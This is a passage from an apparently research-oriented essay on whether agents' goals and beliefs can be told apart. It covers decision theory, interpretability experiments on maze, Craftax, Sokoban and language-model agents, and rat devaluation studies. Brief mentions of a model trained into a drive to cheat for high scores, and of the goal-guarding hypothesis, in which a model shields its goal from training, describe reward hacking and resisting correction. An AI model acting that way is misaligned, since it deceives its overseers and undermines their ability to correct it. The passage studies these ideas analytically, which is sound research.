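The product of probability and utility hasn't changed, so a proposition's utility is still the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the ways it could be true. The ranking hasn't changed either, because *V*′ rises with *V* as long as 1 + *kV* is always positive. Suppose the robot is 50% confident that the cup is on the table, and assigns a utility of 1 to the cup being there and −1 to it not being there. Setting *k* = ½ raises its confidence to 75% and changes the utilities to ⅔ and −2. Both versions rank every proposition in the same order, so we can't tell from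 the ranking whether the robot is 50% or 75% confident that its goal is satisfied.

*Probability is real and value is complex*, a LessWrong post, draws each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal part is its probability and whose vertical part is its probability times its utility. The agent's ranking of propositions depends only on how steeply the arrows rise, so rotating them all together changes the probabilities and utilities but preserves the ranking, provided that no arrow passes the vertical. In the post's example, a traveller must go left or right without knowing which of two equally likely worlds they are in, and the choice has no bearing on which world it is. After a rotation, going left counts as evidence about which world they are in, which is a strange belief for someone deciding which way to go. We could exclude it by requiring that a free choice is never evidence about facts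 it doesn't affect, but that would assume something about the beliefs we are trying to discover.

A discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* describes two ways to make the probabilities unique. The first is to let utility be unbounded. If there are propositions of every utility, however high or low, then any *k* other than zero makes 1 + *kV* negative for some of them. A robot whose goal is a cup on a table is unlikely to have unbounded utilities. The second is to ask the agent directly which of two propositions is more likely. Baccelli had earlier reached a similar conclusion, arguing that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility needs preferences that go beyond choices.

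Behaviour reveals only part of the preference ranking that Jeffrey's theory starts with. That ranking covers everything the agent could prefer to be true, including tomorrow's weather, but an observer sees only choices between things the agent can do.

### When the way of choosing is unknown too

If the observer also doesn't know how the agent gets from beliefs and utilities to a choice, many more combinations of beliefs and utilities fit the agent's behaviour. *Realism and representations in decision theory* cites Lyle Zynda's point, made in 2000, that preferences that maximise expected utility also maximise some other quantity, calculated from degrees of confidence that don't obey the laws of probability.

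*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats how an agent chooses as entirely unknown. In its model, a *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's reasoning, along with its biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer knows exactly how the environment works and what the agent would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help. The observer must work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

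Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that policy from that reward. For example, a broom that fills a cauldron and then stops could have the goal of a full cauldron and a sensible planner, or the goal of an empty cauldron and a planner that always picks the worst way to achieve it.

A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't rescue the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such pair can be used to compute the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because each needs only the policy and a line or two of program:

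- a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with the rewards of the previous pair made negative.

We can also reverse the reward in the sensible pair and use a planner that reverses it back. This gives the same behaviour, and the new pair is nearly the same length, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the broom's goal is a full cauldron or an empty one.

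These results depend on using a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Ordinary languages meet this condition, though one could invent a language in which the sensible pair was the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for people, the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, partly because a sensible account has to quantify people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to state why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A broom or a small trained network might have no such complications, so the sensible pair could be about as simple as the absurd ones, but it still wouldn't be simpler.

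People do attribute goals to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. They may be less reliable for learned agents. For example, most people watching the key-collecting policy during training would have assumed its goal was to open boxes.

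The result undermines descriptions of the agent more than predictions of its behaviour. The observer in this model knows the whole policy, including what the agent does when its camera shows a cup on the table, and so knows whether the agent stops. The absurd pairs imply the same behaviour as the sensible one, but they differ in what would happen if someone changed one part of the agent and left the rest alone. Reversing the goal of a broom that wants a full cauldron would make it try to empty the cauldron, but reversing the reward would have no effect on a broom whose planner ignores rewards. Separability is a claim about the effects of such changes, so a complete record of the unaltered agent's behaviour doesn't establish it.

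### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt of Google DeepMind reach a more encouraging result in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can extract this knowledge from the agent's choices.

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change over time. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal and the history so far as inputs, and always makes the same choice given the same inputs. A simple goal is to reach certain states now, at the next step or eventually. A complex goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between sequences, and the length of its longest sequence is its *depth*. For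 every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

For example, suppose we want to extract a robot's belief about how likely a cup is to stay upright when the robot lets go of it. We have the robot raise one arm and then let go of a cup ten times. It meets its goal if it raises its left arm and the cup stays upright at most *r* times, or if it raises its right arm and the cup stays upright more than *r* times. The arm it raises shows which outcome it is aiming for. Suppose the true chance of the cup staying upright is 70% each time. The chance that it stays upright more than six times is about 65%, so when *r* is 6 a perfect robot raises its right arm. The chance of more than seven is only about 38%, so when *r* is 7 it raises its left. Because the robot switches arms at seven out of ten, we estimate that it believes the chance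 is 70%.

An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. If *P* is the true chance that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

With *P* = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.14 for goals of depth 11 and about 0.045 for goals of depth 101. This bound can be too loose for rare events. If a cup has a one-in-a-thousand chance of shattering, the maximum error at depth 101 is about 0.005, roughly five times that chance, so an agent could meet all the conditions without having learned that cups shatter.

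Some of these strict conditions can be relaxed. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see the whole state, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising.

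*General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent is perfect only at goals about the very next step, its choices reveal nothing definite about how likely each action is to succeed. Such an agent only has to know which action is best. A robot that always picks the more reliable of two grips must rank them correctly, but it might do so whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

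The theorem and Armstrong and Mindermann's result start from different information, although they seem to conflict. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, while inferring an agent's goal requires its policy and a model of the world. Their own procedure derives a model of the world from a policy and a goal. The experimenter sets the goal, and the agent's success at one goal after another is the evidence that it pursues the goals it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is given neither the goal nor the planner.

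The recovered model also differs from a belief in ways that matter for cancellation. It describes what follows from each action, not where the cup is now. In the original theorem the agent sees the whole state, so there is no question of it falsely believing that the cup is on the table. The model also describes the environment as it really is, because that is where the agent succeeds. Richens and colleagues note that one could recover the agent's own view, including its mistakes, by assuming that its choices are close to optimal according to its own model, but this assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

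The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in the model, but not that the model is a separate part of the agent. Even an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain that information, and changing one supposed belief in the table would mean rewriting entries under thousands of different goals. Finding out whether a belief is easier to change in a network requires examining the network's internal structure.

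### Which agents an observer can read

Behaviour best shows which part is belief and which is goal when an agent takes many different goals and faces varied evidence. An experimenter can change the request while keeping the agent's surroundings the same, or change what the agent sees while keeping the request the same. If the agent succeeds at most of what it is asked to do, we have good reason to attribute changes in its behaviour to its goals in the first case and to its beliefs in the second. This assumes that the agent is reasonably competent and isn't pursuing the opposite of each request, but few people would reject that assumption. A robot that will fetch, stack or wash cups on request, in rooms it hasn't seen before, is a good candidate.

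It is hard to tell belief from goal in the behaviour of a network that has only ever heated one house to one temperature. Errors in its target and its thermometer can cancel out, so its behaviour doesn't reveal either. Belief and goal are also hard to tell apart in agents that look only one step ahead and in agents that have stopped for good.

Language models take requests of almost any kind, which makes them more like the robot. But they usually receive the request and the evidence in the same stream of text. If a user writes that the report is finished, the model may stop because it believes this, or because it treats the sentence as an instruction to stop.

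The hardest goals to identify are those that nobody requested. If training has given a model a drive to score well, an experimenter can't just swap that drive for another and see what changes, but can assure the model that it already has full marks and measure how much effort it still puts into cheating. Any remaining effort could come from a strong drive in a model that mostly believes the assurance, or from a weak drive in a model that only half believes it.

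## How trained networks store goals and world models

Researchers have to look inside a network and try changing its goal to find out whether an engineer could do so without changing its beliefs. People who discuss AI risk often assume that this would work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, describes the usual picture as a "goal slot" beside a "goal-pursuing engine". The slot holds the agent's goal, and the engine consists of its world model, its ability to reason about means and ends, and its other skills. In this picture, if someone replaced "cup on the table" with "cup in the sink", the same engine would immediately start pursuing the new goal.

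In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed using such a structure to control AI by "retargeting the search", which meant finding the part of a trained network that does its general planning and pointing it at a goal that people had chosen. The structure also matters for predictions about training. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith considers the suggestion that once a model is aiming at high reward, training will improve only the engine and leave the slot alone, since any other goal there would give the engine a worse target. He observes that this argument makes most sense if slot and engine are quite separable.

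Carlsmith isn't confident that trained networks store goals separately from beliefs. Goal-directedness can be "messy", arising from a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires with no clear line between goals, skills and beliefs. He imagines two equally clever and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to give to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse, because his compassion would distract him and make him gentler with the animals. His values are mixed up with his abilities, so changing what he cares about would also change how well he works.

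Carlsmith treats the difference between clean and messy goal-directedness as a matter of degree, puts humans somewhere in the middle, and says he isn't fully clear on the distinction. He expects varied tasks to favour a general engine, and pressure to be fast in a narrow range of situations to favour habits. The same training could easily include both varied tasks and pressure to be fast.

### Designs with the separation built in

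PlaNet, the model-based agent mentioned earlier, has something close to a separate component for its goal. It condenses camera images into a list of numbers describing the current situation. A learned model predicts how those numbers will change under a sequence of actions, and a reward predictor scores each predicted situation. PlaNet evaluates many sequences this way, concentrates on ones similar to the best so far, carries out the first action of its final choice, and plans again.

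But a replacement reward predictor that gave high scores to cups in the sink would have to work with the existing list of numbers. Training shaped that list partly to predict the old rewards, so the list might represent the table in detail and the sink only roughly.

Having a separate reward predictor also does not ensure that the agent will stop once it reaches its goal. If the predictor gives PlaNet a point for every moment the cup is on the table, then once the cup is there, standing still scores the same as any movement that leaves the cup alone.

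*Successor features*, another technique from reinforcement learning, make the split explicit in a formula:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w* = ψ₁*w*₁ + ψ₂*w*₂ + …

Here *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. Each ψᵢ is how much of some feature of the world the agent expects from then on if it takes that action and afterwards follows its usual policy, with later amounts normally counting for less. Each *w*ᵢ is how much the agent wants that feature.

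Suppose the only feature is how many of the next ten minutes the cup spends on the table, and the cup is now on the floor. The robot predicts 8 minutes if it fetches the cup straight away and 7 if it waits first. With *w* = 1, it fetches the cup. If the engineer changes *w* to −1, the robot's goal reverses but its predictions stay the same. The values become −8 and −7, so it waits, and it will make the same choice again a moment later.

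But one of those predictions is now false. The figure of 7 minutes was based on the robot's usual policy of fetching the cup after waiting, which it will no longer do. Because ψ includes expectations about the agent's own behaviour, it depends partly on what the agent wants and is not pure belief. The robot would have to relearn ψ before its beliefs were accurate again.

In this formula, whether a goal can ever be satisfied depends on how the designer defines the features that ψ predicts, not on the preferences in *w*. Because *w* multiplies each feature by a fixed amount, a robot whose feature is the number of cups on the table values the tenth cup as much as the first. To give it a goal that one cup would satisfy, the designer has to define a different feature, such as "at least one cup is on the table".

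Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that human brains have a looser version of this division and that future AI might too. In his account, a world model that learns by predicting what comes next keeps producing thoughts, including plans. A separate value function, which learns from rewards, scores each thought. High-scoring thoughts persist and lead to action, while low-scoring ones fade. Byrnes thinks this arrangement leaves room for self-deception.

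The value function in this design scores concepts from the world model and does not store a target outcome separately. It may score the idea of a cup on the table just as highly after the robot has put one there. But the world model should no longer generate "I am about to get the cup onto the table" as a realistic plan. If the robot stops, it will be because this plan no longer comes up rather than because the robot values the outcome less.

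### The mouse and the cheese

Developers of most current systems don't build in a division between goals and world models. Richens and colleagues proved that a capable policy must still contain information about how its environment works. However, the policy need not store that information in a separate part. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo raises a related objection to defining a world model by the observations it predicts. He compares this to defining a parliament by the laws it produces, which leaves out the interesting part, how it produces them.

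*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) was one of the first attempts to find a goal inside a trained policy. The policy was a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to steer a simulated mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When it was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right anyway.

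In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, a simple statistical model using three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the length of the path, which is surprising because the mouse had to go around walls. The network seems to have had at least two tendencies, whose strength depended on what was in view, rather than a single goal stored in one place.

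About halfway through the network, its internal activity consists of 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 × 16 numbers each. In eleven of them, high numbers mark the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these eleven channels with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in that maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. When they raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network, the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

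Editing the channels gave only partial control over where the network went. In 13 × 13 mazes, the typical probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen square was about 0.65 after editing one channel and 0.70 after editing all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

Such an edit could change either the mouse's goal or its belief about where the cheese is. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that preceded the paper, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) treated the edited channel as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A reader objected that moving the cheese should change the agent's model of where the cheese is, so the channel more likely encodes a belief. One reply was that the channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under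 slightly different conditions, which would be unexpected if they simply recorded the cheese's location. Another was that "motivation" is just a name for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to the cheese, and that any motivation will look mechanical when examined closely.

Experiments on a network that steers a mouse through mazes suggest that editing its activity changed where it perceived cheese rather than how strongly it pursued cheese. When activity copied from a maze with cheese near the top right was inserted, the mouse went to that spot. When the copied activity came from a maze with cheese far from there, the mouse ignored the copied location, just as it often ignored real cheese in such places. Another edit subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. This made the mouse much less likely to go to the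 cheese, but a vector from one maze generally worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. If the edit had weakened the mouse's desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was, whereas a false perception that one spot was empty would affect only cheese at that spot.

Still, the two readings may not be fully distinct in this network. To distinguish a belief about the cheese from an attraction to it, we would want an agent that could use the same information for another purpose, such as avoiding cheese, but nothing suggests this mouse could. Its signal may be more like the hen's food call, which both marks a place and draws the chicks there.

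The reader also doubted that more capable agents could be steered this way. If an agent makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to work out which change to its beliefs would make it, for example, pet every cat it meets. Steering the mouse by moving its imaginary cheese is therefore weak evidence that one could steer such an agent.

The maze experiment also provides no evidence about whether a goal loses force once it is satisfied. Every training episode ended as soon as the mouse reached the cheese, so training never selected for any particular behavior afterward.

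### A different set of weights for each goal

Craftax is a two-dimensional, Minecraft-style game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. In each episode, an agent earns reward only the first time it completes each achievement on a list, so its training favors goals that lose force once satisfied more than the mouse's training did. A researcher trained a network of about five million weights on a billion steps of the game, then tried two ways of changing its goals.

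The first used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted quite accurately what the agent would do next, such as which achievement it would complete or which item it would make. But probes that received only the agent's observations were about as accurate. For example, if an agent has no wood and is standing beside a tree, one can guess what it will gather next without examining its network. The researcher also tried *steering*, which means adding a pattern to the network's activity while it runs. Patterns taken from the probes did not make the agent pursue other goals.

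The second way was to change the weights. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each copy for only one kind of act, such as killing cows, making torches or putting stone on water. A penalty kept most weights close to their old values. The researcher then transplanted only the most changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original do the new task as well as the retrained copy. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent mostly pursued both.

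This is evidence that some goals are fairly easy to separate from the rest of the network, but not that the network has a goal slot, which could hold any goal. Each goal had its own weights, and the researcher could find them only by first training an agent on that goal. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, as one would expect if they contained fighting skills as well as goals.

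The researcher tentatively interpreted the transplants as strengthening reflexes, such as mining coal whenever it is nearby, rather than redirecting any long-range planning. If this is right, it matters for cancellation, because an agent's belief that it has killed enough cows will not stop a reflex to attack any cow in view unless training has separately made the reflex sensitive to that belief.

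### Plans that predict and direct

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets but can't pull them, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a model-free network that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The network does three rounds of computation before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues had already found that networks of this kind solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute, which suggests but doesn't prove that they plan.

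The probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own steps. They far outperformed probes that were given only the board, the kind of baseline that the Craftax probes did not beat. Across the whole board, the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, the decoded plans became more accurate, so the network was apparently improving them during the pause.

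They then tested whether the plans affected behaviour. They made levels with a short route and a long one, and added the pattern the probe had learned for "never" to the squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction the route took. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. For comparison, they repeated the edits with patterns from random, untrained probes.

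| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, learned patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, learned patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes sent the agent the long way too, so disturbing the network explains some of the effect, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

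These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal, since it still got every box onto a target. They did not locate the goal within the network. That would be difficult in Sokoban, because every level has the same goal and an engineer would have no familiar alternative to substitute.

The decoded plans are also hard to classify as beliefs or goals. "A box will leave this square to the right" is a prediction, but when Bush and colleagues wrote it into the network, the network made it come true. That is close to a besire with a single content. The argument against such a state was that believing the goal satisfied could not switch it off. Here it could, because the content is about a future event. Once the agent has pushed the last box off a square, the correct entry for that square is "never", and a network that keeps its entries up to date has nothing left to do there. The experiments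 do not quite test this, because Bush and colleagues themselves stopped adding the direction pattern once the agent had made the move.

### A language model's map

Language models get their goals in the prompt, so a slot for the goal would be more useful to them than to the mouse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model received a complete map of a grid as text, reasoned in words about where to go, and then chose one move towards a goal square. The probes read its activity just before it began to reason and just after it finished.

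Before reasoning began, a probe could reconstruct a blurry map of the grid. It classified 75.7% of squares correctly on 11 × 11 grids. Across grid sizes, it identified between 83% and 99% of true goal squares, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best estimates of the goal's and agent's positions were off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. Walls were much less distinct in the reconstructed map.

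After reasoning, overall accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to read. A probe predicted the model's first move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases before reasoning, and less often afterwards. So the activity at these points shifted from representing the layout of the grid towards the immediate choice. But the model may not have lost the layout, because it could still refer to the map in its prompt and to its own written reasoning.

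The study also tested whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which the study takes as evidence that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a weak goal. This is plausible, but the figure is limited evidence for it because two of the four directions usually lead towards any given square in open space, so even a map with random errors would make many mistakes look correct. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded maps, so the probes missed some of what guided it.

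An unassigned second goal, collecting keys, sometimes interfered with the assigned one. In grids where a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, but with around 100 pairs of runs, that difference could be chance.

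The study conjectures that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt did not always override this. If so, the model's attraction to keys resembles that of the policy that collected keys when it had no boxes to open. Telling the model that it was doing well at reaching the goal square would not obviously weaken the attraction, because it didn't come from that goal. The model may also have sometimes failed to notice that there was no door.

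### What a probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that information about the goal can be decoded from a network, but not that any part of the network uses it. Similarly, a practised listener could tell the temperature of the water in an electric kettle from its hum, even though the kettle's switch responds to steam and the sound plays no part in it.

In the grid study, the researchers tested whether the model used the decoded map by running it on an altered grid, in which the goal or the agent had moved, and copying the resulting activity into a run on the original grid. Copying the activity in a single layer, at the same points in the text where the probes had found the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. The model probably used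 the positions of the agent and the goal, but apparently not the copy that the probes had read, at least not in any one layer.

A failed probe is equally inconclusive. On the grids where the best probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly, a *linear* probe, which can only add up the network's numbers with fixed weights, classified 39.1% correctly. Someone who had tried only linear probes might have concluded that the model hardly had a map. But a more powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. The move-decoding experiments tested for this by varying the size of the probes, and the largest did not do best.

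Knowing exactly where a network stores its beliefs and goals would not tell us whether its goals lose force when it believes them satisfied. Goals can lose force this way without being stored separately from beliefs, as the kettle's metal disc shows. A network could likewise stop on arrival if it represented only the agent's distance from its goal and moved whenever that distance was above zero.

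Storing goals and beliefs separately is also not enough to make an agent stop once its goal is satisfied. A network that used its position and destination only to plan its route would keep following the route even if it had already arrived, like the programmed agent that finishes its plan after someone else has done the job. Whether the network stops depends on whether its belief that it has arrived affects its choice of action at that moment, and this is determined by how the network is connected rather than where it stores the goal and the belief.

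Storing goals and beliefs separately is useful mainly because it makes experiments easier to interpret. If a network stores only the agent's distance to its destination, and the agent stops when an engineer sets that distance to zero, we can't tell whether the agent now believes it has arrived or has lost its destination. If the network stores position and destination in separate channels, the engineer can change the believed position alone and check that the goal is still there.

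### Training for separation

One could get this advantage by building agents like PlaNet, but the separation may reduce performance. According to Bush and colleagues, the kind of model-free network they studied plays Sokoban better than MuZero, an agent that plans with an explicit learned model. Developers who care mostly about performance may therefore prefer to train an ordinary network and hope that its goals and beliefs turn out to be separable, or use training to make them so.

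Each training update can ordinarily alter any weight in a network. *Gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets the designer decide in advance which weights each kind of training example may alter, so that what the network learns from those examples tends to end up in a chosen part of it. In one test, an agent on a small grid learned to reach two kinds of object using a separate module for each. Its designers could then make it favour one kind by using only that module.

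This method separated one goal from another, but separating goals from beliefs looks harder, because someone has to sort the examples and many examples contain information about both. A robot that drops a cup and gets a low score can learn both how slippery cups are and which outcomes to aim for. A designer might route corrections for wrong predictions to one region and corrections for low reward to another. Even then, the region that learned from reward could build its own rough model of the world if doing so raised the reward.

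A more radical proposal is to train only a predictor and give it no goals. The training text would distinguish statements of fact from things that people have merely said, so that "I want the cup on the table" would count as evidence about the speaker and not as something for the system to pursue. The designers would also ensure that the predictor was never rewarded for the effects of its predictions on the world. The argument that such a predictor would remain free of goals is formal, and it depends on training coming close to ideal probabilistic reasoning. If the proposal worked, anyone who wanted an agent could add a goal from outside and know exactly where that goal was.

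Goals might still distort beliefs when an agent keeps the two in separate parts. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that people who let their wishes decide which futures they imagine damage both their beliefs and their chances of success, because they never consider the outcomes they would most need to prepare for. It contrasts this with imagining the future more or less impartially and then choosing what to do now. The post draws on observations of people and proposes no method for training networks, but agents with separate parts face a similar problem. If PlaNet's world model overestimates how well some actions will turn out, its search will tend to pick those actions. PlaNet may then predict that a plan will satisfy its goal largely because it searched for a plan that seemed likely to.

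## Testing an agent by changing what it believes or wants

An experimenter who can't find a goal inside a network can still change what the agent believes or wants and watch what it does differently. Three such changes are easy to confuse, because each can make an agent stop what it was doing. Suppose the cup is on the floor, and let *p* be the outcome that it is on the table. The push towards fetching it was

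*w* × [*C*(*p* if the robot acts) − *C*(*p* if it does not)],

where *w* is how strongly the robot wants *p* and *C* is its confidence.

- The *value test* changes *w*. An engineer makes the robot care less about where the cup is, and the robot should then put less effort into fetching it.
- The *route test* changes *C*(*p* if the robot acts). The engineer convinces the robot that its left hand can no longer grip, and the robot should switch to its right.
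- The *satisfaction test* changes *C*(*p* if the robot does not act). The engineer convinces the robot that the cup is already on the table and will stay there. The robot should stop, although it wants the cup there as much as before.

The value test shows whether an agent's actions depend on how much it wants their outcome, and the route test shows whether they depend on its beliefs about how to get that outcome. An agent that passes both acts on something like a goal and a belief. But only the satisfaction test shows whether the goal loses force once it is satisfied. The programmed agent that always finishes a plan it has begun could pass the other two tests whenever it chose a new plan, yet it would carry on with its plan after someone else had put the cup on the table.

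If the robot stops, the engineer can check whether it still has the goal by telling it that the cup is actually on the floor and seeing if it goes back to work.

### A rat that no longer likes its reward

Psychologists developed the value test on animals and call it *outcome devaluation*. Adams and Dickinson (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, 1981) ran it on hungry rats in three steps.

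1. The rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. They also received a second food that did not depend on pressing.
2. With no lever to press, some rats ate the pellets and then became ill, so they came to dislike pellets. Others became ill after eating the second food.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less. The comparison rats had been ill too, so illness alone can't explain this. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats can't have learned to press less by tasting them then. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. Psychologists call this kind of behaviour *goal-directed*.

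Even the rats that disliked the pellets still pressed the lever somewhat, and Dickinson suspected that this was habit. Adams tested the idea by varying the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not. On the usual reading, long practice had produced a *habit*, a direct link from seeing the lever to pressing it. The link does not include the pellet, so disliking the pellet does not weaken it. Other researchers have trained rats for a long time without getting this result, so practice alone may not be enough to produce a habit.

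The animal's experience during practice also seems to matter. In a later experiment, two groups of people practised the same two actions, which earned different video clips, and both groups performed each action equally often. One group could choose between the actions during practice, while the other had only one available at a time. The experimenters then showed everyone one of the clips until they were tired of it, and offered both actions. The people who had practised choosing picked the action that earned the other clip, but those who had practised without a choice picked the two actions equally. Dickinson and his colleagues suggested that people who perform the only available action at a steady, high rate stop finding out what happens when they don't perform it, and so lose the belief that the action makes a difference. An agent trained only on unfinished tasks might similarly have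 no useful belief about what happens if it does nothing.

Experimenters sometimes devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill instead of making it ill. Although the animal has just had what it wanted, this tests satiation rather than cancellation, because a full stomach makes food less attractive and so lowers *w*. The experiment doesn't show what the animal would do if it merely believed that it had eaten.

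### Breaking the link between action and outcome

*Contingency degradation* is a kind of route test in which the food stays as attractive as before, but pressing no longer helps to get it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe a strong version in which pressing prevents a reward that would otherwise arrive. A goal-directed animal should stop pressing, while an animal with a habit should continue for some time.

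In a milder version, food arrives whether or not the animal acts. This comes close to a satisfaction test, because it raises *C*(*p* if the animal does not act). *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement* (1980) describes pigeons that pecked less when they got free food. When the free food stopped, they resumed pecking at nearly 200 pecks a minute, then slowed again over later sessions. The paper concludes that free food reduced pecking but not the tendency to peck under other conditions.

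That is what we would expect if the birds' goal had gone dormant while they believed food was coming anyway. But the birds were also eating the free food, so they may have been less hungry, or too busy eating to peck. It is hard to test the effect of belief alone in pigeons, because the experimenter has to make them expect food without giving them any.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained goal-directed actions by model-based learning and habits by model-free learning. A model-based learner evaluates how good each predicted outcome would be now, whereas the simplest model-free learner stores one number for each action, based on how well that action has worked out before.

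Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets, worth 8 to it, or pull a chain for sugar water, worth 5. Illness then makes the pellets worth 0.

| | Value of lever | Value of chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either learner, before the illness | 8 | 5 | Lever |
| Model-based learner, after the illness | 0 | 5 | Chain |
| Model-free learner, after the illness | 8 | 5 | Lever |

The model-free learner still prefers the lever because its 8 is a record of past rewards, and nothing has happened at the lever since then to change it. It has to press the lever and get pellets it dislikes before the number falls. If each reward *r* moves the stored value *Q* a tenth of the way towards it,

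new *Q* = *Q* + 0.1 × (*r* − *Q*),

then the lever's value falls to 7.2 after one unpleasant pellet and to about 4.7 after five, when the learner finally prefers the chain. When neither food arrives during the test, pressing earns 0 for every rat. The lever's stored value then falls at the same rate whether or not the rat dislikes pellets, so relearning can't produce a difference between the two groups.

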